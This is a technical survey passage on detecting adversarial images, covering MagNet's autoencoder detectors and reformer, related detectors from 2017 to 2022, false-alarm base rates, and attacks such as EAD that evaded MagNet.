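Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of dimensions from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so they could estimate $d$ from the rate of growth. Their estimates were between 7 and 13 for MNIST, between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, although an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. As a check, they applied the method to pictures of dogs made by a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates were about ten.

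Pope and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis controversial, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the low-dimensional structure isn't guaranteed to have the mathematical properties of a manifold. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown (2022) found that common image datasets fit a collection of separate manifolds with different dimensions better than a single manifold.

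Meng and Chen use the idea of a manifold loosely. They call an image normal if the process behind the task produces it with non-negligible probability, so a picture of a tiger is not normal for a task where people write digits, because they will practically never produce one. Meng and Chen assume that normal images form a manifold. They define an image as adversarial if it is not normal and the classifier disagrees with human judgment about it. Adversarial images therefore lie off the manifold partly by definition, but experiments need to test whether a detector can measure how far off they are.

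The low dimension gives some reason to expect that it can. If CIFAR-10 images have 26 dimensions to vary in, then a small random change to an image will on average have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold, and the rest will point away from it. But an attacker doesn't choose the change at random. An adversarial image also starts from a normal one, so its distance from the manifold can't exceed the distortion, which the attacker tries to keep small.

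Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier gets adversarial images wrong. An image may lie far from the manifold of normal data, such as a picture with no digit in it, and a digit classifier must still choose a digit because it can't reject the image. Or the image may lie close to the manifold, in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant images and a reformer to move the nearby ones back towards the manifold. The name comes from comparing the manifold to a magnet that attracts only nearby iron particles.

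### Detecting an image by its reconstruction error

An image passes through the detectors first, and MagNet rejects it if any of them raises an alarm. The simplest kind of detector uses only an autoencoder. Its encoder turns the image $x$ into an internal representation, and its decoder turns that back into an image $ae(x)$. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared difference between the two over the training images:

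$$L = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \|x - ae(x)\|_2^2$$

The detector's score for a new image is the reconstruction error,

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

where $p$ selects the norm. Meng and Chen use it as an estimate of the distance from $x$ to the manifold, since the autoencoder has practised only on normal images. They found that two detectors were enough, one with $p = 1$ and the other with $p = 2$. The $L_2$ norm gives more weight to large differences than the $L_1$ norm does. Take an MNIST reconstruction that is off by 0.01 in all 784 pixels and another that is off by 0.5 in one pixel. The $L_1$ error is 7.84 for the first and 0.5 for the second, but the $L_2$ error is 0.28 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

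As in feature squeezing, the defender sets each threshold using only normal images, which in MagNet are held out from training. Meng and Chen let each detector on MNIST reject at most 0.1% of these images, while Xu and colleagues allowed 5% for feature squeezing as a whole.

The autoencoders are small. The one for CIFAR-10 has three convolutional layers, each with three 3 × 3 filters, for a total of about 250 trained parameters. It never reduces the size of the image, so its internal layers have room for every input value, and it could in principle learn just to copy the input. Meng and Chen added random noise to the training images and trained the network to reproduce the clean versions, which discourages copying. But each output pixel depends only on a 7 × 7 patch of the input, so the network can learn what small patches of photographs look like but cannot detect whether the whole image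 resembles a truck. In practice it is perhaps closer to a smoothing filter with learned settings than to a model of the manifold.

### Comparing predictions on an image and its reconstruction

An autoencoder also makes small errors on normal images, and these can hide a faint perturbation. Reconstruction error therefore works as a signal only when the perturbation is large, as Wiyatno and colleagues note. Meng and Chen observed that the classifier's predictions for an adversarial image $x$ and its reconstruction $ae(x)$ could be very different even when the two images were nearly identical. Their other kind of detector therefore compares the prediction vectors $f(x)$ and $f(ae(x))$, where $f$ is the classifier. Feature squeezing looks for the same prediction inconsistency, but uses a squeezer instead of an autoencoder.

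Feature squeezing compares the two vectors by their $L_1$ distance, while MagNet uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. That measure is built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two lists of probabilities $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and grows when $Q$ gives little probability to a class that $P$ considers likely. It is awkward as a score because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, and because it becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to a class that $P$ considers possible. The Jensen-Shannon divergence solves both problems by comparing each list with their average:

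$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

With natural logarithms it runs from 0 to about 0.693.

### The temperature

Meng and Chen ran into a numerical problem with this score. When the largest logit is far ahead of the others, the softmax function gives the top class a probability very close to 1. If this happens for both the image and its reconstruction, the two prediction vectors look almost the same, even when the logits behind them are very different. They solved this by dividing the logits $l_i$ by a temperature $T > 1$:

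$$\text{softmax}(l)_i = \frac{\exp(l_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j / T)}$$

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes without changing their ranking. MagNet uses the temperature only to compute this score.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the logits (20, 5) for an image and (12, 8) for its reconstruction. Reconstruction has removed most of the evidence for the top class, whose lead has dropped from 15 to 4. At $T = 1$ the prediction vectors are (0.9999997, 0.0000003) and (0.982, 0.018), and the divergence is only about 0.006. At $T = 10$ they are (0.818, 0.182) and (0.599, 0.401), and the divergence is about 0.030, nearly five times as large.

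Raising the temperature further doesn't always help. The following table repeats the calculation at a third temperature and for an image on which the classifier is far more confident:

| Lead of the top class, on the image and on its reconstruction | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 4 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| 80 and 40 | practically 0 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

At $T = 40$ both vectors in the top row are close to an even split, so they again differ very little. For the more confident image, $T = 40$ gives the largest divergence of the three. Meng and Chen found the same pattern when they varied the strength of the Carlini-Wagner attack. A low temperature worked better on images that the classifier got wrong with low confidence, and a high temperature on high-confidence errors. They used two of these detectors on CIFAR-10, at $T = 10$ and $T = 40$. Changing the temperature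 also changes the scores of normal images, so each detector needs its own threshold.

### The reformer

If no detector flags the image, MagNet passes it to the reformer, another autoencoder. The classifier then receives only the reformer's output, whereas feature squeezing keeps the prediction on the original image.

A good reformer should not change how normal images are classified, but should move adversarial images close to normal ones. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise, but noise changes both kinds of image indiscriminately. An autoencoder has learned what normal images look like, so it should move an adversarial image towards them. In their MNIST examples, the perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ attack had no visible pattern. After the reformer processed the images, the differences that remained had the shape of the digits.

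Before MagNet, Gu and Rigazio had found that an autoencoder could undo at least 90% of the errors that adversarial images caused, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Security Matters*. But an attacker could treat the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network and make new adversarial images against it, and the combination could be even easier to fool than the classifier alone. MagNet added the detectors and an attempt to keep the attacker from knowing which autoencoder was in use.

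### What MagNet's accuracy counts

Meng and Chen report most of their results as "accuracy", the percentage of adversarial images that a detector rejects or that the classifier labels correctly after MagNet reforms them. The detection rate counts only the rejected images. If MagNet receives 100 adversarial images, rejects 60, and classifies 30 of the other 40 correctly, its accuracy is 90% and its detection rate is 60%.

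On a normal image, a defence is correct only if it outputs the right class, so rejecting the image counts as an error. A defence that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 100% on adversarial images and 0% on normal ones, so accuracy on adversarial images is informative only alongside accuracy on normal images.

### Results against static attacks

The MNIST version of MagNet had two reconstruction-error detectors and a reformer. It did not compare predictions, because Meng and Chen found it accurate enough without doing so. Its MNIST results therefore provide no evidence that inconsistent predictions indicate an attack. The CIFAR-10 version had one reconstruction-error detector, the two detectors that compare predictions, and a reformer.

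All the attacks were untargeted and static. The table shows the accuracy without and with MagNet, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on the distortion in the stated norm:

| Attack | Norm | MNIST setting | MNIST, without → with | CIFAR-10 setting | CIFAR-10, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 96.8% → 100.0% | $\epsilon = 0.025$ | 46.0% → 99.9% |
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | $\epsilon = 0.010$ | 91.1% → 100.0% | $\epsilon = 0.050$ | 40.5% → 100.0% |
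| BIM | $L_\infty$ | $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 95.2% → 100.0% | $\epsilon = 0.010$ | 28.6% → 96.0% |
| BIM | $L_\infty$ | $\epsilon = 0.010$ | 72.0% → 100.0% | $\epsilon = 0.025$ | 11.1% → 99.9% |
| BIM | $L_2$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 86.7% → 99.2% | $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 18.4% → 76.3% |
| BIM | $L_2$ | $\epsilon = 1.0$ | 76.6% → 100.0% | $\epsilon = 0.50$ | 6.6% → 83.3% |
| DeepFool | $L_\infty$ | | 19.1% → 99.4% | | 4.5% → 93.4% |
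| Carlini-Wagner | $L_2$ | | 0.0% → 99.5% | | 0.0% → 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_\infty$ | | 0.0% → 99.8% | | 0.0% → 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | $L_0$ | | 0.0% → 92.0% | | 0.0% → 77.5% |

On MNIST, MagNet scored above 99% on nine of the ten attacks and 92.0% on the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack. These scores overstate its strength, because six of the ten attacks left the unprotected classifier with an accuracy of at least 72%, which means most of those images did not fool it even without MagNet. The FGSM attacks were particularly weak, with a limit of 0.010 at most, while Xu and colleagues allowed changes about thirty times as large on the same dataset. DeepFool and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks were the only serious tests on MNIST.

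The CIFAR-10 attacks did far more damage, and MagNet's accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 100%. The 99.9% and 100% scores exceed the classifier's 90.6% accuracy on normal images, which suggests that the detectors were rejecting nearly everything in those tests, including the many FGSM images that the classifier still got right. Each of those rejections counts as a success for MagNet.

MagNet also did better against larger perturbations. Doubling the perturbation limit for the $L_2$ version of BIM raised MagNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.3% to 83.3%, even though the unprotected classifier did worse. A bigger change takes the image further from the manifold and makes it easier to reject. This may be why FGSM, which mostly got past feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, was so ineffective against MagNet. However, the two papers' settings and measures are too different for a direct comparison.

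With MagNet, accuracy on normal MNIST images fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The detectors can explain only part of the CIFAR-10 loss. They were set to reject at most 0.5% of normal images based on reconstruction error and 1% based on each of the two comparisons, so together they should have rejected at most about 2.5%. The remaining 1.3 points or more presumably came from the reformer, which blurred some detail that the classifier needed.

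### The dip at middling confidence

Meng and Chen also varied the confidence $\kappa$ of the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack (how far the wrong class must lead) from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. The unprotected classifier got nearly every image wrong at every setting. MagNet's accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST but dipped in the middle of the range on CIFAR-10.

At low confidence, the adversarial image lies just across the boundary between two classes and close to the manifold. It is too similar to normal images for the detectors to reject, but a small correction by the reformer is enough to restore the right class. At high confidence, the attack has to change the image so much that the reformer can't undo the change, but the reconstruction error is large enough for a detector to reject the image. At intermediate confidence, the reformer can't undo the change, and the detectors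 don't catch it because it is still too small.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained above 80% even in the dip, which Meng and Chen present as a success. But an attacker can find the dip by trying a few values of $\kappa$, without knowing anything about MagNet. The 93.7% in the table is therefore not the worst case, even for this one static attack.

Meng and Chen thought MNIST would have shown the same dip if their classifier and MagNet had not been strong enough there to prevent it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, trained their own copy with the published settings and could not reproduce the original scores. Their copy did have a dip on MNIST, at confidence levels between 10 and 20, and a different static attack got past this copy most of the time.

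### Picking one of eight autoencoders at random

Meng and Chen did not expect MagNet to withstand an attacker who knew all its parameters. The reformer and the classifier together form another classifier, and any imperfect classifier has adversarial images. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the combination, every resulting image fooled it.

To defend against grey-box attacks, "MagNet" proposes hiding the defence's parameters. The idea comes from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as the key stays secret. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or each image.

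The autoencoders have to differ enough that an image made to fool one won't fool the others. Meng and Chen trained $n$ of them together with the loss

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x), \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} ae_j(x)\Big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The left-hand sum rewards accurate copies, as before. The other sum measures how far each copy differs from the average copy, and subtracting it rewards disagreement among the autoencoders. A larger $\alpha$ gives more diversity but worse reconstructions.

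In the experiment, they trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.2$. They removed the detectors, because the Carlini-Wagner attack can handle only one network at a time, and set the confidence of the attack to 0 to make up for this. For each of the eight autoencoders, they made adversarial images that fooled the classifier behind it, then tested those images with every autoencoder in turn:

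| Reformer in use | Accuracy on the adversarial images |
|---|---|
| The one the attacker targeted | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| One of the other seven | 90.5% to 94.1% |
| Picked at random from all eight | 80.3% to 81.7% |

The figure of about 80% follows almost entirely from the number of autoencoders. The attacker guesses the right one of the eight an eighth of the time and then always succeeds. The rest of the time, MagNet handles about 93% of the images, and seven eighths of 93% is about 81%. Using more autoencoders would bring the result closer to 93%, as long as the attacker kept aiming at only one. Accuracy on normal images was 89.0% with a random choice, so the diversity itself lowered it only slightly.

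The experiment is a limited test of the idea, because Meng and Chen did not try to fool several autoencoders at once, though they acknowledge that the defence depends on this being infeasible. The comparison with cryptography is also generous, since a choice among eight autoencoders is a key of only three bits. If the defender picks one at random for each submission, an attacker who sends the same image eight times has about a two in three chance of hitting the targeted autoencoder at least once.

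### The two assumptions behind the design

Meng and Chen state that MagNet depends on two assumptions. The first is that detector functions exist that measure the distance between an image and the manifold of normal images, and the second is that reformer functions exist whose output looks close to the input and lies closer to the manifold. They took their results as evidence that both assumptions were probably true, but warned that the attacks they had tested might not have been powerful enough. A year later, Li and colleagues reported that Carlini and Wagner had completely or mostly broken the defence.

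Later work on anomaly detection, which uses autoencoders to find any kind of unusual input, gives reasons to doubt that reconstruction error can do what the detector assumption requires. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, begin with a linear autoencoder, whose output is $ae(x) = VV^\top x$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so that $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix. For any input of the form $a = Vc$,

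$$ae(a) = VV^\top V c = Vc = a$$

The reconstruction error is 0 however long $c$ is and however far $a$ lies from the training data. Pixel values have limits, so an image can't be arbitrarily far away, but a similar failure occurs with images. Bouman and Heskes trained a nonlinear autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched its internal representation for inputs it reproduced well. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

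They did not find such images in every case, since the outcome depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting point of training. Networks with sigmoid units, which MagNet uses, were also less affected. But a defender who has only normal images can't tell whether a particular autoencoder has this weakness, because low error on those images doesn't rule it out.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trace the failure to the gap between what an autoencoder must reproduce and what it can reproduce. Suppose the normal data form two groups, one along the horizontal axis of a plane and the other along the vertical axis. A linear autoencoder that reproduces the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also reproduce their sum, (1, 1), which belongs to neither group. A nonlinear network can in principle learn the two lines alone, but an ordinary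 training loss measures only errors on normal data, so it doesn't penalise the network for reproducing other points as well. An autoencoder with too little capacity, by contrast, keeps what the groups have in common but loses what is specific to each, which raises the error on normal data and causes false alarms.

Yamaç and colleagues propose a training method that pushes the network's output away from deliberately perturbed inputs. They can guarantee the effect only near the perturbations used in training, so the defender again has to guess what an attack will look like, a guess MagNet was meant to avoid.

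The reformer assumption also has a weakness, because the manifold contains normal images of every class. If an attacker pushes an image of a truck well into the region for automobiles, the nearest normal image may be an automobile. Even a perfect reformer would then move the truck image closer to the manifold but leave it in the wrong class.

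## Related detectors and what the static scores showed, 2017 to 2019

Median filters and autoencoders are two of many ways to get a second prediction. Between 2017 and 2019, other groups rotated the image, added noise to it, rounded its colours by an amount that depended on the image, or altered the classifier instead of the image. They all expected an adversarial image's predicted label to change more easily than a legitimate image's. Most reported high detection rates against static attacks, but they used different classifiers and attacks, and their false positive rates varied widely.

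### Adapting the noise reduction to the image

In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) found that no single amount of rounding suited both digits and photographs. On MNIST, rounding to two grey levels changed the predicted class of 93.86% of FGSM images, while rounding to six levels changed only 7.25%. On ImageNet, rounding to two levels caught 94.35% of the attacks, but it also changed the class of so many legitimate photographs that six levels worked better overall.

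The MNIST result is consistent with the size of the attack, which changed pixel values by 0.2. With four levels, each covering a range of 0.25, a black pixel raised to 0.2 still rounds back to black, and the detection rate was 93.04%. With five levels, each range covers only 0.2, so the same pixel reaches the edge of the next range, and the detection rate fell to 13.26%.

Liang and colleagues therefore let the image's entropy decide how strongly to filter it:

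$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness $i$. A blank image has an entropy of 0, and an image that uses all 256 values equally has an entropy of 8. The filter keeps two brightness levels when the entropy is below 4, four when it is between 4 and 5, and six when it is above 5. In the last case, it also smooths the rounded image, then gives each pixel either its rounded value or its rounded and smoothed value, whichever is closer to the original.

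The detector raises an alarm if filtering changes the predicted class, so it needs no threshold. But even a small shift in the predictions can cause a false alarm. The classifier labelled one legitimate photograph of mixed fruit a pineapple with 19.55% confidence, with lemon next at 10.85%. Filtering made lemon the top prediction, so the detector wrongly flagged the image. Feature squeezing compares whole prediction vectors, so it would probably have given this image a fairly low score.

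In static tests with FGSM, DeepFool and two of the Carlini-Wagner attacks, Liang and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.00% and a false positive rate of 2.13%. About four fifths of the adversarial images came from MNIST. Splitting their counts by dataset, on the assumption that each test used as many legitimate images as adversarial ones, gives a less even picture:

| Dataset | Successful adversarial images | Detection rate | False positive rate |
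|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17,375 | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet | 4,298 | 90.7% | 6.9% |
| Both | 21,673 | 95.0% | 2.1% |

FGSM was again the hardest attack to detect on photographs. Doubling its pixel change from 1/255 to 2/255 lowered the detection rate on ImageNet from 89.56% to 78.90%. Liang and colleagues left out $L_0$ attacks because a filter strong enough to remove such large changes would also damage the picture's content.

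They say the method needs no prior knowledge of attacks, and they criticise the first version of feature squeezing for using adversarial images to set its threshold. But they chose their own rounding levels, entropy limits and smoothing filter by testing them on FGSM images. The same settings also worked against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which is decent evidence that they were not specific to FGSM.

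### Rotating, shifting and adding noise

An attack tunes each change to a particular pixel position, so moving the image slightly should disrupt the attack. Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, made 45 versions of each image by combining nine shifts (none, or one or two pixels in any of four directions) with five rotation angles. The classifier outputs ten logits for each version, and a small neural network uses all 450 logits to decide whether the image is adversarial.

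This design combines prediction inconsistency with a trained detector. The detector can learn which patterns of disagreement matter, but it needs adversarial images for training. The classifier must also run 45 times per input, compared with four times for feature squeezing with three squeezers.

Tian and colleagues detected nearly 99% of Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ images in static tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A detector trained only on that attack also caught at least 96.7% of FGSM images and 99.9% of BIM images, so it had learned something common to these attacks. That test used pixel changes of 0.1 to 0.5, which are typical for MNIST, so the result is little evidence that the detector would catch the faint BIM changes that got past feature squeezing on photographs.

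To isolate the effect of the attack, Tian and colleagues also removed every legitimate image that the classifier got wrong, from training and test data alike. But a deployed detector will receive such images too, and the classifier's predictions on them are often unstable even without an attack.

*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) describes a simpler detector based on small rotations. Turning an image by half a degree changed the classifier's confidence much more on adversarial images than on clean ones. The detector caught 79.3% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. At some angles, confidence varied no more on adversarial images than on clean ones, so the result depends on the angle.

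Random noise can play the same role as a rotation. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann add noise $\eta$ to the image many times and measure how much another class $z$ gains on the predicted class $y$:

$$g_{y,z}(x, \eta) = \big[Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_z - Z(x)_y\big]$$

where $Z$ gives the logits. Noise shifts the logits of legitimate images too, so the test compares the average gain with the gains usual for legitimate images of class $y$. On an adversarial image the true class tends to gain unusually much, which also gives the defender a guess at the right label. Logits keep differences that the softmax function hides when the classifier is very confident, the same problem that MagNet handles with its temperature.

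### Changing the network

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made many slightly altered copies of the classifier instead of altering the image. The method borrows from software testing, where engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them. On average, the most effective alteration was to multiply the weights of a few randomly chosen neurons by −1. Wang and colleagues kept only the copies that retained at least 90% of the original accuracy.

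The score is the label change rate, the share of damaged copies $f_i$ that disagree with the original classifier $f$:

$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

where $F$ is the set of copies. With 0.5% of the neurons inverted in each of 500 copies, the average rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Images | Average label change rate |
|---|---|
| Legitimate, classified correctly | 5.05% |
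| Legitimate, classified wrongly | 32.18% |
| FGSM | 27.87% |
| Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | 33.95% |
| DeepFool | 47.70% |
| JSMA | 47.75% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how close adversarial images lie to the boundary between two classes. Most attacks stop soon after the image crosses the boundary, and damaging the network moves the boundary slightly, so a nearby image can easily end up on the other side. If this is right, an attack that pushes the image well past the boundary should be harder to detect, as the longer BIM attack was for the dropout detector.

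The table also supports the doubt about Tian's test data. On average, legitimate images that the classifier gets wrong change their label more often than FGSM images do. Wang and colleagues define these misclassified images as adversarial, so flagging one counts as a success. That may be reasonable for an operator who wants to avoid wrong predictions, but it is a false alarm for one who wants to find attackers.

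Running hundreds of networks on every image would be slow, so the detector uses a sequential test. It runs one damaged copy of the network after another and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. On average it needed 74 copies for MNIST and 86 for CIFAR-10. The defender can prepare the copies in advance, and each then takes less than a millisecond to classify an image.

On average, the detector caught 96.4% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. At these settings it also wrongly flagged 10.3% of correctly classified MNIST images and 26% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. Raising the threshold reduced these false alarms but also lowered the detection rate.

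*Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018) had applied mutation to the image. Wang and colleagues changed the network instead, and compared their scores with those of a method that counts how often random changes to the image change the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, changing the network gave a higher ROC-AUC for JSMA (97.3% against 87.5%) and Carlini-Wagner (92.6% against 83.9%), while changing the image did slightly better for FGSM (91.0% against 89.6%). But Wang and colleagues seem to have taken the other method's scores from earlier publications, so differences between the classifiers and attack settings may explain part of the gap.

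Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) used a capsule network and compared images instead of predictions. In this kind of network, each class has a group of units, called a capsule, that describes how the object appears, for example its slant or thickness. They trained the network to reconstruct the input using only the winning class's capsule, and flagged the input if the reconstruction differed too much from it.

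A capsule network's reconstruction error is similar to MagNet's, but the reconstruction depends on the predicted class. MagNet's autoencoder can reproduce a truck well even if the classifier labels it an automobile. A capsule network that predicts "automobile" reconstructs the image as an automobile, which should not match the truck. However, the defender needs a network trained to make such reconstructions, while MagNet and feature squeezing can protect an existing classifier.

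### Feature squeezing and MagNet on the same attacks

Xu and colleagues did run a direct comparison with MagNet. They set up MagNet's detectors as Meng and Chen describe them and tested both methods with the same classifiers and adversarial images. They then raised the feature-squeezing thresholds until its false positive rate matched MagNet's:

| Dataset | False positive rate of both | Feature squeezing, detection rate | MagNet, detection rate |
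|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

MagNet was clearly better on MNIST, where it uses only reconstruction error and feature squeezing compares predictions. Feature squeezing was better on CIFAR-10, where both methods compare predictions, but each caught less than two thirds of the attacks.

Feature squeezing detected far fewer attacks under the stricter thresholds. At false positive rates of 4% to 5%, it had detected 98.15% of the successful attacks on MNIST and 84.53% on CIFAR-10.

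Feature squeezing's developers ran this comparison, and they had chosen their squeezers for good results on these same attacks, an advantage MagNet did not have. MagNet is also sensitive to how it is trained, since Lu and colleagues could not reproduce its published scores. Deliberate bias is unlikely, because MagNet scored higher on MNIST, but feature squeezing's 11-point lead on CIFAR-10 might not hold up in an independent test.

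The comparison also leaves out MagNet's reformer, which might have corrected the classifier's answer on some images the detectors missed. The dataset held only 1,000 legitimate digits, so a false positive rate of 0.40% corresponds to at most four of them, and one or two more would have changed the rate noticeably.

### How many alarms are real

The tests used about as many adversarial images as legitimate ones, while attacks on a real classifier are usually rare. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacks, and the detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

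$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Feature squeezing had a detection rate of roughly $d = 85\%$ and a false-positive rate of roughly $f = 5\%$ on CIFAR-10. At those rates, if one input in 1,000 is an attack, only about 1.7% of the alarms are real. Perfect detection would raise this only to about 2.0%, because nearly all the alarms come from legitimate images.

The same calculation with reported rates shows how much the false positive rate matters:

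| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms, if 1 input in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation, CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Small rotations | 79.3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Adaptive noise reduction, both datasets | 95.00% | 2.13% | 4.3% |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10, strict threshold | 61.88% | 1.28% | 4.6% |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.46% | 1.28% | 3.8% |
| MagNet, MNIST | 95.61% | 0.40% | 19.3% |

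The model mutation detector has one of the highest detection rates in the table but the lowest share of alarms that are real. Feature squeezing misses many more attacks with the strict threshold than at a false positive rate of 5%, but its alarms are nearly three times as likely to be real.

At a detection rate of 85%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085% for half of the alarms to be real. A test with 1,000 legitimate images can't confirm a rate that low, because it would produce less than one false alarm on average.

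An operator can partly solve this problem by counting alarms per client. If a legitimate client sends 20 images and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five or more alarms is about 0.3%. A client who sends 20 successful adversarial images should cause about 17 alarms. This works against persistent attackers, but not against one who needs only a single image to evade detection. Legitimate clients may also send many similar images, which would make false alarms come in clusters.

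### A static attack that MagNet missed

The detection rate in these calculations also depends on which attacks the testers chose. Lu and colleagues showed this in 2018 when they tested MagNet with an attack that Meng and Chen had not used. The attack targeted only the unprotected classifier and was not adapted to evade MagNet.

The elastic-net attack, or EAD, is a small modification of the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack. It searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

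$$c \cdot f(x') + \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \beta \|x' - x\|_1$$

where $f$ is the penalty for failing to fool the classifier and the $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives back the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Because of the $L_1$ term, each step of the attack restores the original value of every pixel that has changed by $\beta$ or less, and reduces every larger change by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a change of 0.08 disappears and a change of 0.50 becomes 0.40. The attack therefore mainly changes the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

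Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. They counted an attack as successful only if the detectors accepted the image and the classifier still got it wrong after the reformer had processed it:

| Attack | MNIST, success rate | MNIST, average $L_2$ distortion | CIFAR-10, success rate | CIFAR-10, average $L_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | 10% | 1.477 | 52% | 0.126 |
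| EAD, $\beta = 0.001$ | 46.2% | 2.165 | 69.2% | 0.242 |
| EAD, $\beta = 0.01$ | 87.8% | 2.509 | 74.5% | 0.380 |
| EAD, $\beta = 0.1$ | 90.2% | 2.803 | 78.6% | 0.681 |

On MNIST, a modest change to the attack reduced the share of adversarial images that MagNet stopped from nine in ten to one in ten. The EAD images had a larger $L_2$ distortion, which should have made them easier for MagNet to reject. Meng and Chen's own results contained a hint of the problem, since MagNet scored lowest on MNIST against the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack, which also concentrates its changes in a few pixels.

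The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack already succeeded 52% of the time against this copy of MagNet, although Meng and Chen had reported an accuracy above 80% at every confidence level. Much of the failure is therefore due to the weakness of the copy, whatever caused it, and the rest is due to the $L_1$ term.

The attack also benefited somewhat from the choice of $\kappa$, the lead it requires for the wrong class. The success rates for EAD come from settings of 15 or 20, within the range where MagNet is weakest on MNIST. An attacker who knew nothing about MagNet would have had to guess a good value or try several, which would not take long in a range from 0 to 40.

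Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet on MNIST by giving the autoencoders 256 filters per layer and adding detectors that compare predictions. Adding these detectors to the default version lowered accuracy on ordinary test digits from 99.13% to 97.75%, because they rejected some legitimate images. The changes improved the defence, but the EAD attack remained effective against it.

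## Tests with attackers who know the detector, 2017 to 2022

Nearly all the results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, including the elastic-net attack that got past MagNet. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for images that both fool the classifier and get a low score from the detector.

### Why an adaptive test is different

Such an attacker needs an altered image $x'$ that meets three conditions at once:

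$$g(x') \neq g(x), \qquad s(x') \le \tau, \qquad \Delta(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

where $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold. A static attack pursues a wrong class and a small distortion but leaves the score to chance. The static detection rate is therefore the share of high scores among the images that one particular attack happens to find. In an adaptive test, the question is whether the attacker can find any image at all that meets the three conditions. A detector that flags 99% of the images from known attacks still fails if the attacker can reliably find one of the others.

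The condition on the score can't make the attacker's job easier. Every image that gets past both the classifier and the detector also fools the classifier alone, so the smallest change that beats both is at least as large as the smallest change that beats the classifier. A good detector forces the attacker to make changes that a person would notice. Researchers running adaptive tests therefore need to report the distortion along with the success rate. With no limit on distortion, an attacker could replace a picture of a 7 with a real picture of a 3, which the detector should accept.

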